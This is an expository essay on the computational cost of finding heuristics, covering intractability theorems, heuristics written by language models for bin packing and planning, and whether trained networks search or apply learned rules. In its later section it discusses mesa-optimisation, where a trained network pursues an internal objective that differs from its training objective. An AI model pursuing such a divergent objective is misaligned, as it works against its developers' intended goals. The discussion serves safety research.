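This is because a list of logical conditions, as in 3-SAT, can be turned into a network in which each variable is a fair coin toss and one further node records whether all the conditions hold. We set that node to true and estimate the probability that the first variable is true. If the conditions have a solution, an estimate of at least one half means the real probability can't be zero, so some solution makes that variable true. An estimate below one half likewise means that some solution makes it false. We fix the variable accordingly and repeat for each remaining variable. With 100 variables, 100 rough estimates produce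 a complete assignment, which can be checked quickly. If the assignment fails, the conditions have no solution.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, finds a similarly abrupt jump in difficulty for decisions. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient or wait. Treating is worth 10 if the patient is ill and 6 if not, and waiting is worth 2 if the patient is ill and 10 if not. The doctor knows exactly how a test produces its results, but has to work out what a given result implies. A doctor who ignores the result and always treats gets at least 60 per cent of the best possible expected value. Liu proves that, if P differs from NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee 61 per cent after every result of every possible test. This holds even for tests with only two possible results, because the process that generates the results can encode a hard computational problem.

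Gigerenzer's group can't use these theorems against Bayesians and then dismiss the ones about toolboxes. Both kinds concern the worst case.

### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

The adaptation theorems rule out a fast method that succeeds in every environment that has a suitable design. A fast method could still succeed in nearly all of these environments, or in the only one that matters to a given agent. The no-free-lunch theorem, by contrast, averages over all environments and concerns missing information.

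One might object that evolution is only random mutation and selection, not a method for solving problems. Rich and colleagues agree with this description but argue that it doesn't help, because a random search can't reliably solve problems that no fast algorithm can solve. (This relies on another unproven assumption, accepted by most researchers, that randomness doesn't make NP-hard problems easy.) Adding culture and individual learning doesn't help either, since those are computations too.

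A better reply is that evolution never had to be reliable. It worked on one planet, and lineages whose heuristics failed there died out. Rich and colleagues grant in the 2019 paper that people might have acquired a good toolbox by extraordinary luck, but point out that luck is no explanation. That is fair, but evolution could have succeeded without either extraordinary luck or a method that always works, because the environment may have features that make good heuristics easy to find.

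Computer scientists have a precise way to state what such a feature would do. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time of at most

f(k) · n^c,

where n is the size of the input, c is a fixed number, and k is the parameter, a number that measures some particular feature of the input. The function f can grow as fast as it likes, but it depends on k alone. Such a problem can be NP-hard and still be easy whenever k is small, however large the input.

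Suppose an agent is looking for the best rule of the form "act if any of these cues is present", with k possible cues and n situations. It can try each of the 2^k sets of cues on all n situations, which takes about 2^k · n checks. The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of cues but only linearly with the number of situations. With 10 cues and a million situations, the search takes about a billion checks, or one second at a billion checks a second. Doubling the number of situations increases the time to two seconds. With 100 cues and a million situations, the search takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

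Czerlinski and her colleagues tested take-the-best on 20 problems with at most 19 cues each, and 19 cues have only 524,288 subsets. But someone had already picked those cues from everything one could record about a house or a city. A general-purpose agent that had to pick its own cues would face many more candidates, so the hard work would have moved again, this time to choosing the cues.

The computer scientists Tarek Besold and Robert Robere want to require this kind of tractability in artificial intelligence. Their "Tractable Artificial and General Intelligence Thesis" holds, roughly, that a model of a cognitive ability is acceptable only if it is fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. They also consider a requirement based on approximation, for systems that only need to come within a set factor of the best answer. Some colleagues told them that these standards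 were too lenient because human-level thought should take time at most proportional to the size of the input.

That complaint has some merit. The definition allows f(k) to be 2 to the power 2^k, which already exceeds 10³⁰⁸ when k = 10. The proposal is still more useful than requiring polynomial time on every input, which would exclude most abilities worth having. Under the proposal, designers must specify what has to be small, and anyone can then check whether it is small in the tasks the system will meet.

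Liu shows that sampling is enough if the decision maker may do badly after some unlikely signals and the number of possible signals is not too large. The decision maker simulates the process that generates the signals many times and acts on the frequencies. This gets arbitrarily close to the best average result, with any chosen level of confidence below certainty. Neither restriction alone makes the problem tractable in general.

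Rich and colleagues end their 2020 paper with a similar thought. They doubt that evolution supplied all the mind's methods ready-made, and think it more likely that evolution equipped people to build their own. This would require the world to be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present tasks that can be solved, and perhaps friendly to evolution as well as to thought. They admit that this is not yet an explanation. Their theorem about environments with suitable toolboxes implies that a friendly world would have to contain good heuristics and also make them findable.

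### Learning human-like intelligence from data

Van Rooij's group later applied the same kind of argument to machine learning and reached a much stronger conclusion. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If so, any AI system built in the near future would be at best a decoy, a machine that only appears to think like a person.

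The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like system from examples of human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto sets out her task, called AI-by-Learning, in a reply. As Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, states it, she can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b. She has to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than a given limit K, for which

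Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are appropriate, a random choice is right 5 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's algorithm only has to do better than that by some margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either. These requirements seem very weak, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that if she can't meet them, real engineers certainly can't build a human-like mind.

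The proof that she can't starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which other researchers had already proved intractable. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with one more bit. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts the last bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which.

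Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it these examples, presenting each string as a situation and the last bit as the behaviour. If a perfect program exists, her method has a fair chance of finding one that beats chance, and we can confirm this on new examples. About a thousand tests are enough to clearly distinguish a program that is right 55 per cent of the time from a coin toss. If no short program beats chance, her method can't find one, however often we run it. Enough runs and tests would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So Ingenia has no such method, a result van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem.

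Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning during the argument. At the start, it is the distribution of human behaviour. By the time Ingenia's method receives the strings of bits, D can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. A method that learns very well from human behaviour might fail completely on arbitrary strings of bits, and then it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

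The proof works if D may be any such distribution, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can compute, which researchers have known since the 1980s. The same conclusion about the distribution of human behaviour would be very important, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved it. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For instance, the moves people make in chess follow the rules of chess. By contrast, Guerzhoy's examples of unlearnable distributions include the output of cryptographic functions, which are designed to be hard to invert.

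Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. He points out that the proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, in case anyone suspects that ImageNet really is intractable and the network was lucky.

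Van Rooij and colleagues also present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia's situation is so idealised. But they made her task easier in some ways, such as giving her unlimited access to examples, and harder in another, since her method has to cope with any distribution. To establish a lower bound, they would need to prove that these changes never make the task harder overall, and they haven't. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular list of logical conditions intractable because satisfying such lists is NP-hard in general. A fast algorithm exists if each condition involves only two variables.

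To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that it contains something as hard to learn as the worst case. The most promising approach might be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the output of hard ones. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because they can hold so little in memory. If they use pen and paper, the data may include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. If someone deliberately removes those steps, the data may become unlearnable, but only in the uninteresting sense that messages encrypted with a secret random key are unlearnable. A repaired proof would probably also have to address inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet had a design well suited to pictures, and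 a proof would have to rule out a design equally well suited to human behaviour.

In June 2026, *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, in which van Rooij and Olivia Guest restate the argument, mainly as a warning to psychologists. In the preprint, they repeat the claim that the 2024 paper showed human-level AI to be intractable by machine learning, and predict that the sun will die before anyone creates such AI that way. They do not cite Guerzhoy or answer his objection.

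The claim is narrower according to a footnote in the preprint: AI systems may predict or imitate human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", but cannot do so across all domains. Labelling photographs is such a task, but the footnote does not answer the ImageNet example, because the proof never uses the breadth of human ability. The proof needs only a distribution that is hard to learn, and a narrow task can involve one, as in cryptography. Breadth may well make human behaviour harder to learn than photographs, but that is a conjecture about people and their world that the theorem does not support.

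The part of the 2024 argument that still holds is therefore a general theorem about learning. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can beat chance on every source of data that some short, efficient program predicts perfectly. We don't yet know whether human behaviour is one of the sources on which fast methods fail, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it can be learned.

The theorems about adaptation hold up better, because Rich and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion from them. If P differs from NP, no fast method finds a suitable set of heuristics in every environment that has one. In that case, saying that evolution or training found a heuristic doesn't fully explain why it works until someone identifies what made it possible to find.

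## Can good heuristics be found at an affordable cost?

An agent pays to find a heuristic once, and then pays to run it every time. Suppose the search for a heuristic takes 1,000,000 units of computation, the heuristic takes 1 unit per case, and an exact method takes 101. Each use saves 100 units, so the heuristic has paid for itself after 10,000 uses. If its answers are worse than the exact ones by an amount worth 50 units, each use saves only 50, and the heuristic needs 20,000 uses. In general, the number of uses needed is

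N = F / (e − h − q),

where F is the cost of finding the heuristic, e and h are the costs per use of the existing method and the heuristic, and q is the value lost per use because the heuristic's answers are worse. When no exact method is feasible, the existing method is usually an older heuristic, and q is negative if the new one gives better answers.

The formula assumes that later cases resemble the ones the agent used in its search. A heuristic that needs 10,000 uses to make up for F will not do so if conditions change after 5,000 uses and the agent has to search again. F is also easy to underestimate, because it includes failed attempts, the computation used to test candidates, and the time of the people who set up the search.

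If P differs from NP, the theorems about adaptation imply that F must sometimes be enormous. They don't establish how large F is for the problems people want to solve, but researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on that.

### Learned heuristics for Go

A typical position in the board game Go offers about 200 moves, and for decades nobody could write a formula that judged positions well. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in a 2017 paper, learned to judge them by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules.

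Its neural network takes a position and produces two heuristics, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, so the search can focus on the promising ones. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Earlier Go programs evaluated a position partly by playing quick games from it to the end. The value estimate replaces those games with one pass through the network.

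To choose a move, the program runs many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

P(a) is the policy's probability for move a, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it from this position, and N is the sum of N(a) over all moves from this position. Q(a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, and c sets how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

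Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves, and c is 1.

| Move | Policy | Times tried | Average value | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The next simulation follows B because the program has examined it much less than A, even though A has looked better so far. A move's second term shrinks each time the program tries it, so the program will keep choosing B only if B's average value stays high enough.

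During training, the program recorded how often the search had tried each move and who won the game. It then adjusted the network to bring the policy closer to those frequencies and the value closer to the game's result. The improved network made later searches better, and those searches gave it better examples to learn from.

The 2017 paper measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. The full program reached 5,185 points. The network alone, which played the policy's most probable move without any search, reached 3,055. On this scale, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet it was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion using a large search.

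Training had thus turned a great deal of search into a heuristic that takes one pass through a network. This took a lot of computation. The strongest version played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, or about 9 × 10¹² simulations if a game lasts 200 moves. DeepMind could run that many because a computer can generate and score any number of Go games from the rules alone. Few tasks outside games allow this, and even in Go the program still needed search during play to reach its full strength.

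### Heuristics written by language models

AlphaGo Zero's heuristics consist of millions of numbers that people can't interpret. A language model can instead write a heuristic as a short program, which an automatic search can then repeatedly improve.

1. A person supplies a program that scores heuristics, a set of sample problems, and usually the rest of the algorithm, with a gap where the heuristic goes.
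2. The language model receives some of the best heuristics so far and writes a new one.
3. The scoring program runs the new heuristic on the sample problems.
4. The system keeps the heuristics with the best scores and goes back to the second step.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced a system of this kind called FunSearch. One of their test problems was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. The standard rule, Best Fit, chooses the fullest bin that has room for the item. FunSearch searched for a better formula for scoring the bins.

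It needed about a million requests to the language model. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) got similar results with 2,000. Their system, also called Evolution of Heuristics or EoH, keeps a population of 20 heuristics, each stored as code with a plain-English description of its main idea. In every round it makes five kinds of request, 20 times each. Two are for new heuristics, either as different as possible from some existing ones or based on an idea that those share. The other three are for modifying a heuristic, changing its constants, or removing redundant parts. The best 20 heuristics survive each round, and the search ends after 20 rounds.

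Liu and colleagues compared the results on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve often used to model real packing problems. The figures show, as percentages, how far the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound on the number needed.

| Items | Bin capacity | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.87 | 3.78 | 2.24 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
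| 10,000 | 100 | 4.09 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4.50 | 6.75 | 2.13 |

Both systems had trained on five instances with 5,000 items and a capacity of 100. In the last row, where the item count and capacity both differ from those in training, FunSearch's heuristic is worse than Best Fit.

The feedback loop makes a large difference. When Liu and colleagues asked the same language model for 10,000 heuristics without feeding any results back, the best heuristic's excess averaged 2.44 per cent over three runs. The full system averaged 0.66 per cent with a fifth as many requests. But even 2.44 per cent is well below Best Fit's 4.08 per cent, which suggests that these instances were easy to improve on.

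The number of requests needed has kept falling. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports an excess of 0.55 per cent on Weibull instances after about 200 requests, compared with 0.68 per cent for FunSearch. Part of the reduction may come from reusing earlier work. Liu and colleagues also reached 0.55 per cent when they put FunSearch's published heuristic into their starting population, and a newer language model's training data may include such heuristics.

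AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the loop to larger programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how language models produce variants of the better programs in a population, and a scoring program, usually written by the user, determines which survive. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. If the company's figure is roughly right, the heuristic would save more computing than almost any search for it would have used, because it runs constantly on an enormous number of machines.

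Others have since obtained comparable results with open software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But people still have to set up all these systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts working with AlphaEvolve and found that they spent "significant effort over many months" discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

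### Heuristics for planning

Unlike a bin-packing program, a planner has to handle many different problems. Relaxation gives it a heuristic for any formally described problem without a search for one, so a heuristic for a particular domain is worth writing only if it is better than the one from relaxation. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested whether language models could write such domain-specific heuristics from a description of the domain and two example tasks.

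For each of eight domains, they made the same request 25 times, ran all 25 heuristics on 99 training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. They did not repeat this process. The planner then used the chosen heuristic in a greedy search on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. In the block-stacking domain, for example, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488.

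With heuristics written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the planner solved 373 of the 720 test tasks, compared with 243 with the relaxation estimate from FF and 120 with no heuristic. Although the planner was written in Python and slow, Corrêa and colleagues report that it also solved more tasks with their heuristics than a planner using a fast C++ version of the FF estimate.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF estimate | DeepSeek R1 |
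|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 24 | 66 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 |

In the Spanner domain, an agent walks down a corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and can't turn back. Relaxation treats the agent as still being everywhere it has been, so FF's estimate doesn't account for spanners left behind, though a heuristic written for the domain can. The language model's heuristics brought no improvement in Sokoban and Floortile. Heuristics from a much smaller model solved only 214 tasks in all, fewer than FF's estimate did.

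A bad heuristic can waste time in this system but can't produce an invalid plan, because the search uses only legal actions. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) also has a language model write the heuristic and a search build the plan, but for problems involving quantities such as fuel. Its planner matched the best specialised planners in many cases, without calling the language model again during planning.

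### The dispute over bin packing

FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics were among the first evidence that language models could discover better algorithms, and they have attracted the closest scrutiny. Nobody disputes that they beat Best Fit on the kind of data used to find them. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) lists results for four standard sets with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. On the set with the fewest items, FunSearch's heuristic used 5.3 per cent more bins than the lower bound, and Best Fit used 5.81 per cent more. On the set with the most items, FunSearch's heuristic used 2.47 per cent more and Best Fit 4.94 per cent more.

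Sim and colleagues then compared five heuristics written by language models with five designed by people, on 6,064 instances from 12 other datasets. Best Fit came first overall and had the lowest or joint-lowest average excess on ten of the datasets. FunSearch's heuristic for evenly spread sizes came second. FunSearch's heuristic for Weibull sizes came last on every dataset, including one with a different Weibull distribution, and its overall excess was almost 20 times Best Fit's. Retuning the constants in the programs made little difference.

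This comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised heuristics. FunSearch searched for a rule that exploits one known distribution, whereas Best Fit relies on no assumptions about item sizes. A warehouse whose parcels always follow the same distribution would be right to use the specialised rule. Sim and colleagues quote an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch run on Google's cloud service. If each bin costs a dollar and the heuristic saves about 3.4 bins for every 100 needed, as it did on Weibull instances with 5,000 items, a $1,400 run pays for itself after about 41,000 bins. If the distribution changes, the heuristic could use far more bins than Best Fit.

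Another objection is that the search was unnecessary. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found that one simple idea explains most of the heuristics' success. Suppose no item is smaller than 20, and an item of size 50 arrives when a bin has 60 units free. Best Fit may put it there, which leaves 10 units that no later item can use. It is better to leave the bin open for an item between 55 and 60, as long as enough items are still to come.

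Herrmann and Pallez turned this idea into a rule with two thresholds, a and b.

1. If the item would leave at most a units free in some bin, put it in the one where it fits most tightly.
2. Otherwise, use a bin in which it would leave at least b units free.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The best thresholds for evenly spread sizes were a = 5 and b = 24, and with them the rule used 0.71 per cent fewer bins on average than FunSearch's heuristic. With slightly different thresholds, it beat FunSearch by 0.12 per cent and EoH by 0.15 per cent on Weibull sizes. These margins are small, but the rule is far simpler, and with adjusted thresholds it also beat the language models' heuristics on other distributions. All the experiments, including choosing the thresholds, took a few minutes on a laptop.

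Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that FunSearch made progress on an established open problem. Online bin packing has a long history, but they found no earlier work on these distributions, so Best Fit had no specialised competitors before FunSearch. They found the programs hard to interpret as well. FunSearch's formula for Weibull sizes effectively avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, but this number isn't in the code, and they discovered it only by recording the program's decisions.

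The two experts concede that knowing something better than Best Fit existed may have helped them. This matters because that knowledge came from the million requests. Their rule shows that a good heuristic for these instances took little effort to find, at least for experts with a working example, but it doesn't show that anyone would have looked for one without that example.

### Heuristics that still work on new cases

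Poor results on new cases remained a problem in 2026. Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, tested several systems on four industrial problems, each with about 30 instances, and used half of the instances for training. Their score, which is at most 1, combines solution quality with the share of instances that have a valid solution. In planning pickups and deliveries within time windows, EoH scored 0.560 in training but 0.314 on new instances. Yu and colleagues' system, LaGO, scored 0.882 in training and 0.808 on new instances. It searches for two heuristics together, one that builds a first solution and one that decides how to improve it, and it keeps heuristics that succeed on different instances. On a compiler scheduling problem, LaGO's score fell more, from 0.783 to 0.636, but it stayed ahead of the other systems.

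Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, give a formula for how far such a search can go wrong. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and the search returns the heuristic with the lowest loss on n training instances, its expected loss on new instances exceeds the best possible by at most

√(I / 2n).

I measures how much information the chosen heuristic carries about the training instances. If the search picks the best of a million candidates fixed in advance, I is at most the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. With 1,000 instances, the heuristic's expected loss is then within 0.083 of the best. With five instances, the formula gives 1.17, which guarantees nothing because losses never exceed 1. The heuristic may still do well, but a search that tries more candidates on the same few instances has more opportunity to fit their chance features, as regression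 did with small samples.

The strongest of these 2026 results deals with a different weakness, that a good average can hide bad failures. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had the language model Claude Opus 5 write rules for admitting requests to a batch of limited capacity on graphics processors. The existing rule was first come, first served. They trained on two days of records from Microsoft's Azure service and tested on five later days.

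| What the search optimised | Average improvement | Request streams made worse | Change over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average of the worst 5% | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

When the search optimised average performance, the language model wrote rules that rejected low-value requests in favour of better ones later. This works well on long streams, but on short ones the better requests never come. Adding difficult streams to the training data didn't solve the problem, because the search still scored rules by their average performance.

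Karimi and colleagues instead compared the new rule's cost H′ with the old rule's cost H on the same stream, and minimised the average of Δ = H′ − H over the 5 per cent of streams where the new rule did worst by comparison. They call this average CVaR(Δ). If it is negative, the new rule must also be better on average, since the worst 5 per cent can't have a lower average than the whole. It also follows that the new rule's largest shortfalls from the optimum are smaller on average than the old rule's. If OPT is the lowest possible cost for a stream, then H′ − OPT = (H − OPT) + Δ. The worst 5 per cent of a sum never averages more than the worst 5 per cent of each part added together, so

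CVaR(H′ − OPT) ≤ CVaR(H − OPT) + CVaR(Δ).

Nobody has to calculate OPT, which would often be intractable. A test on fresh streams establishes, with 99 per cent confidence, whether CVaR(Δ) is negative. Across seven problems, 24 of 35 searches produced a heuristic that passed. The guarantee is statistical and covers only streams from the same distribution, but it holds even if nobody understands the program.

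### Chosen instances and worst cases

The theorem of Rich and colleagues concerns methods that must work in every environment that has a suitable set of heuristics, so these successes don't contradict it. Each success shows that good heuristics could be found in one environment with a certain amount of computation. The successes don't show how often such searches work, because researchers choose problems on which they expect progress and seldom publish searches that found nothing.

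Bin packing is the most informative case because Herrmann and Pallez identified what made the heuristic easy to find. Items have a minimum size and many of them arrive, so a good rule depends mainly on two thresholds. If each threshold has 100 possible values, there are only 10,000 rules to test. This is the kind of small parameter that makes a problem fixed-parameter tractable. The planning results show that good heuristics could be found for block stacking and not for Floortile, but the scores alone don't show why.

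Sceptics can fairly say that much of the hard work was done before the searches began. Language models learn from text that includes decades of human work on algorithms, and Corrêa and colleagues' prompt contained two heuristics written by people, one of them a perfect heuristic for Gripper. This earlier work also makes the searches affordable, because millions of users share the cost of training a language model and each search accounts for only a tiny part of it.

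It is harder to say what a search costs in total, because the published figures cover different parts of it.

| Search | Published figure |
|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 1 million requests, $800 to $1,400 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 2,000 requests |
| *GigaEvo* | about 200 requests |
| Corrêa and colleagues, all experiments | about $7 in model fees |
| AlphaEvolve | months of expert effort, with no price |

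The $7 doesn't include testing the heuristics. With 25 candidates, 99 training tasks and a limit of five minutes per task, testing could take up to 206 hours of processor time per domain. Testing also takes significant computation in other systems. In *Efficient Heuristics Generation for Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict the scores of some candidates instead of running them, which cut total search time by 7 to 59 per cent.

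Results also vary from one search to the next, so a user may have to pay for several. Liu and colleagues reported that EoH's heuristic for the travelling salesman problem came within 0.2 per cent of the best-known tour on a standard 200-city instance. When Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure, the gap was 2.39 per cent.

A company that packs millions of bins or schedules jobs around the clock can easily recover these costs. A general-purpose agent may meet a given kind of problem only a few times, often without a program that can score its attempts. It would then use the resulting heuristic too rarely to justify the search, so it has to rely on heuristics that it can derive immediately, as in relaxation, or that it learned in training.

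## Do trained models search, or apply many learned rules?

In training, an agent might learn a search procedure much like A*, or a large collection of rules, each linking some feature of a situation to a response. Their behavior can look the same for a long time.

Suppose a delivery agent plans routes between 1,000 towns joined by 3,000 roads. One version stores a route for each of the 499,500 pairs of towns. Another stores the road map and searches it. Both give the same answers until a bridge closes. The first version then keeps sending drivers to the bridge, while the second, once the closure is marked on its map, finds a detour that no driver has used before.

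The difference matters for safety. An agent that searches for ways to reach an objective can find ones nobody foresaw, and if the objective is slightly wrong, the agent will pursue it just as resourcefully. A model that applies many learned rules may have no single objective to pursue.

Training is an optimiser, because it adjusts a network's parameters to score well on a training objective. Sometimes the resulting network may also be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser, its objective the mesa-objective, and the phenomenon mesa-optimisation. The two objectives can differ, because training selects directly for behaviour and not for the objective behind it. For example, a network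 trained on mazes whose exits are all green might end up searching for green things rather than exits.

### The case for learned rules

Hubinger's group expected training to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to store good behaviour. In the delivery example, a short search program and 3,000 stored roads replace half a million stored routes.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) objects that the shortest program for a task is often hopelessly slow. Training usually fixes the amount of computation in advance and looks for the parameters that give the best results within that limit. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications per step. Each alternative that such a network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into better rules, but parameters are plentiful, so the network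 can easily store a long list of rules.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, makes a similar point about the size of the search. A model with 10¹⁵ operations can't evaluate 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then the result depends mostly on how it came up with them.

Vendrov allows that training may well produce search in some cases, such as randomly generated mazes, where there are few regularities to base rules on. He also limits his claim to search, because a system can pursue a goal without comparing alternatives. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on below a set temperature, and a network without internal search could likewise have something like an objective.

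### The case for learned search

John Wentworth, who defends the argument from compactness, thinks that people who say search takes too much computation are picturing a crude kind that proposes complete plans and throws away the bad ones. Efficient search breaks a problem into parts and uses heuristics. Relaxation can produce those heuristics for any problem whose constraints the agent knows, so one compact procedure could replace many separate sets of rules. It would save more space when the training tasks are more varied.

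Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps to find a route between any two of the 1,000 towns. Search can also split a problem into smaller searches. A route across the country may pass through a central town, and finding each half is the same kind of problem as finding the whole. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can solve both halves, so training should favour search that works for many goals over search with one goal built in.

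Vendrov added both arguments to his post as caveats. The second applies best to networks that can run the same procedure repeatedly. Most language models are transformers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed series of layers. To repeat a procedure more times than its layers allow, a transformer has to write out intermediate results and read them back.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of simplicity training favours. Vendrov thinks training favours small parameter values, which don't necessarily produce a short program. A commenter on his post replied that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible parameters, so training is more likely to find them. Neither had a proof that covers large networks.

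Vendrov and Wentworth also disagree about what "search" means. Vendrov calls a process search if it evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Wentworth defines search as accepting problems from a broad class and returning solutions, by whatever method. Human experts search in Wentworth's sense but hardly in Vendrov's, because they seldom evaluate more than a few dozen possibilities.

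### Search built from rules

Another commenter asked Vendrov why a network had to do either pure search or none. The commenter expected it to learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree.

Some arithmetic makes this middle position attractive. Suppose the quality of an agent's plans follows a bell curve, and the agent can tell which plan is best. On average, the best of 100 plans is about 2.5 standard deviations better than the first, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. If learned rules raise the average plan by 3 standard deviations, one such plan is better on average than the best of 100 ordinary ones. Comparing ten of the improved plans adds another 1.5, for a total of 4.5, which is close to the gain from comparing a million ordinary plans. Most of the gain in this example comes from the rules,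 but a little search still adds enough to justify the extra computation.

These arguments date from before researchers had examined the inner workings of many networks. Findings since then differ depending on where the search might take place: inside the network, in the reasoning trace a model writes before it answers, or in separate software that calls the network.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

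Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find which components matter. They ran a model on one calculation, replaced one component's activity with its activity during another, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to compute the answers.

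Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a narrow rule. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Some others respond when the first number is even. Such rules could combine to produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results below 165. Only 158 satisfies all three, so the model could find the answer even though none of the rules performs the subtraction.

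The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They also examined Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought its accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the rules had probably not replaced an earlier, more general method.

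This is strong evidence that a language model can do a task with many separate rules even when a general algorithm exists. It is only indirect evidence about search, because arithmetic doesn't require search. The alternative to the rules was the digit-by-digit method taught in school. These models read each number up to some limit as a single token, which makes that method hard to use. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might work differently. The models also had to answer without writing any steps.

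### A network that plans in Sokoban

The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is closer to Vendrov's mazes, and the evidence from Sokoban favours search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the internal workings of a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Nobody had given it a planning method or a description of what each move does. The network is recurrent. It runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move.

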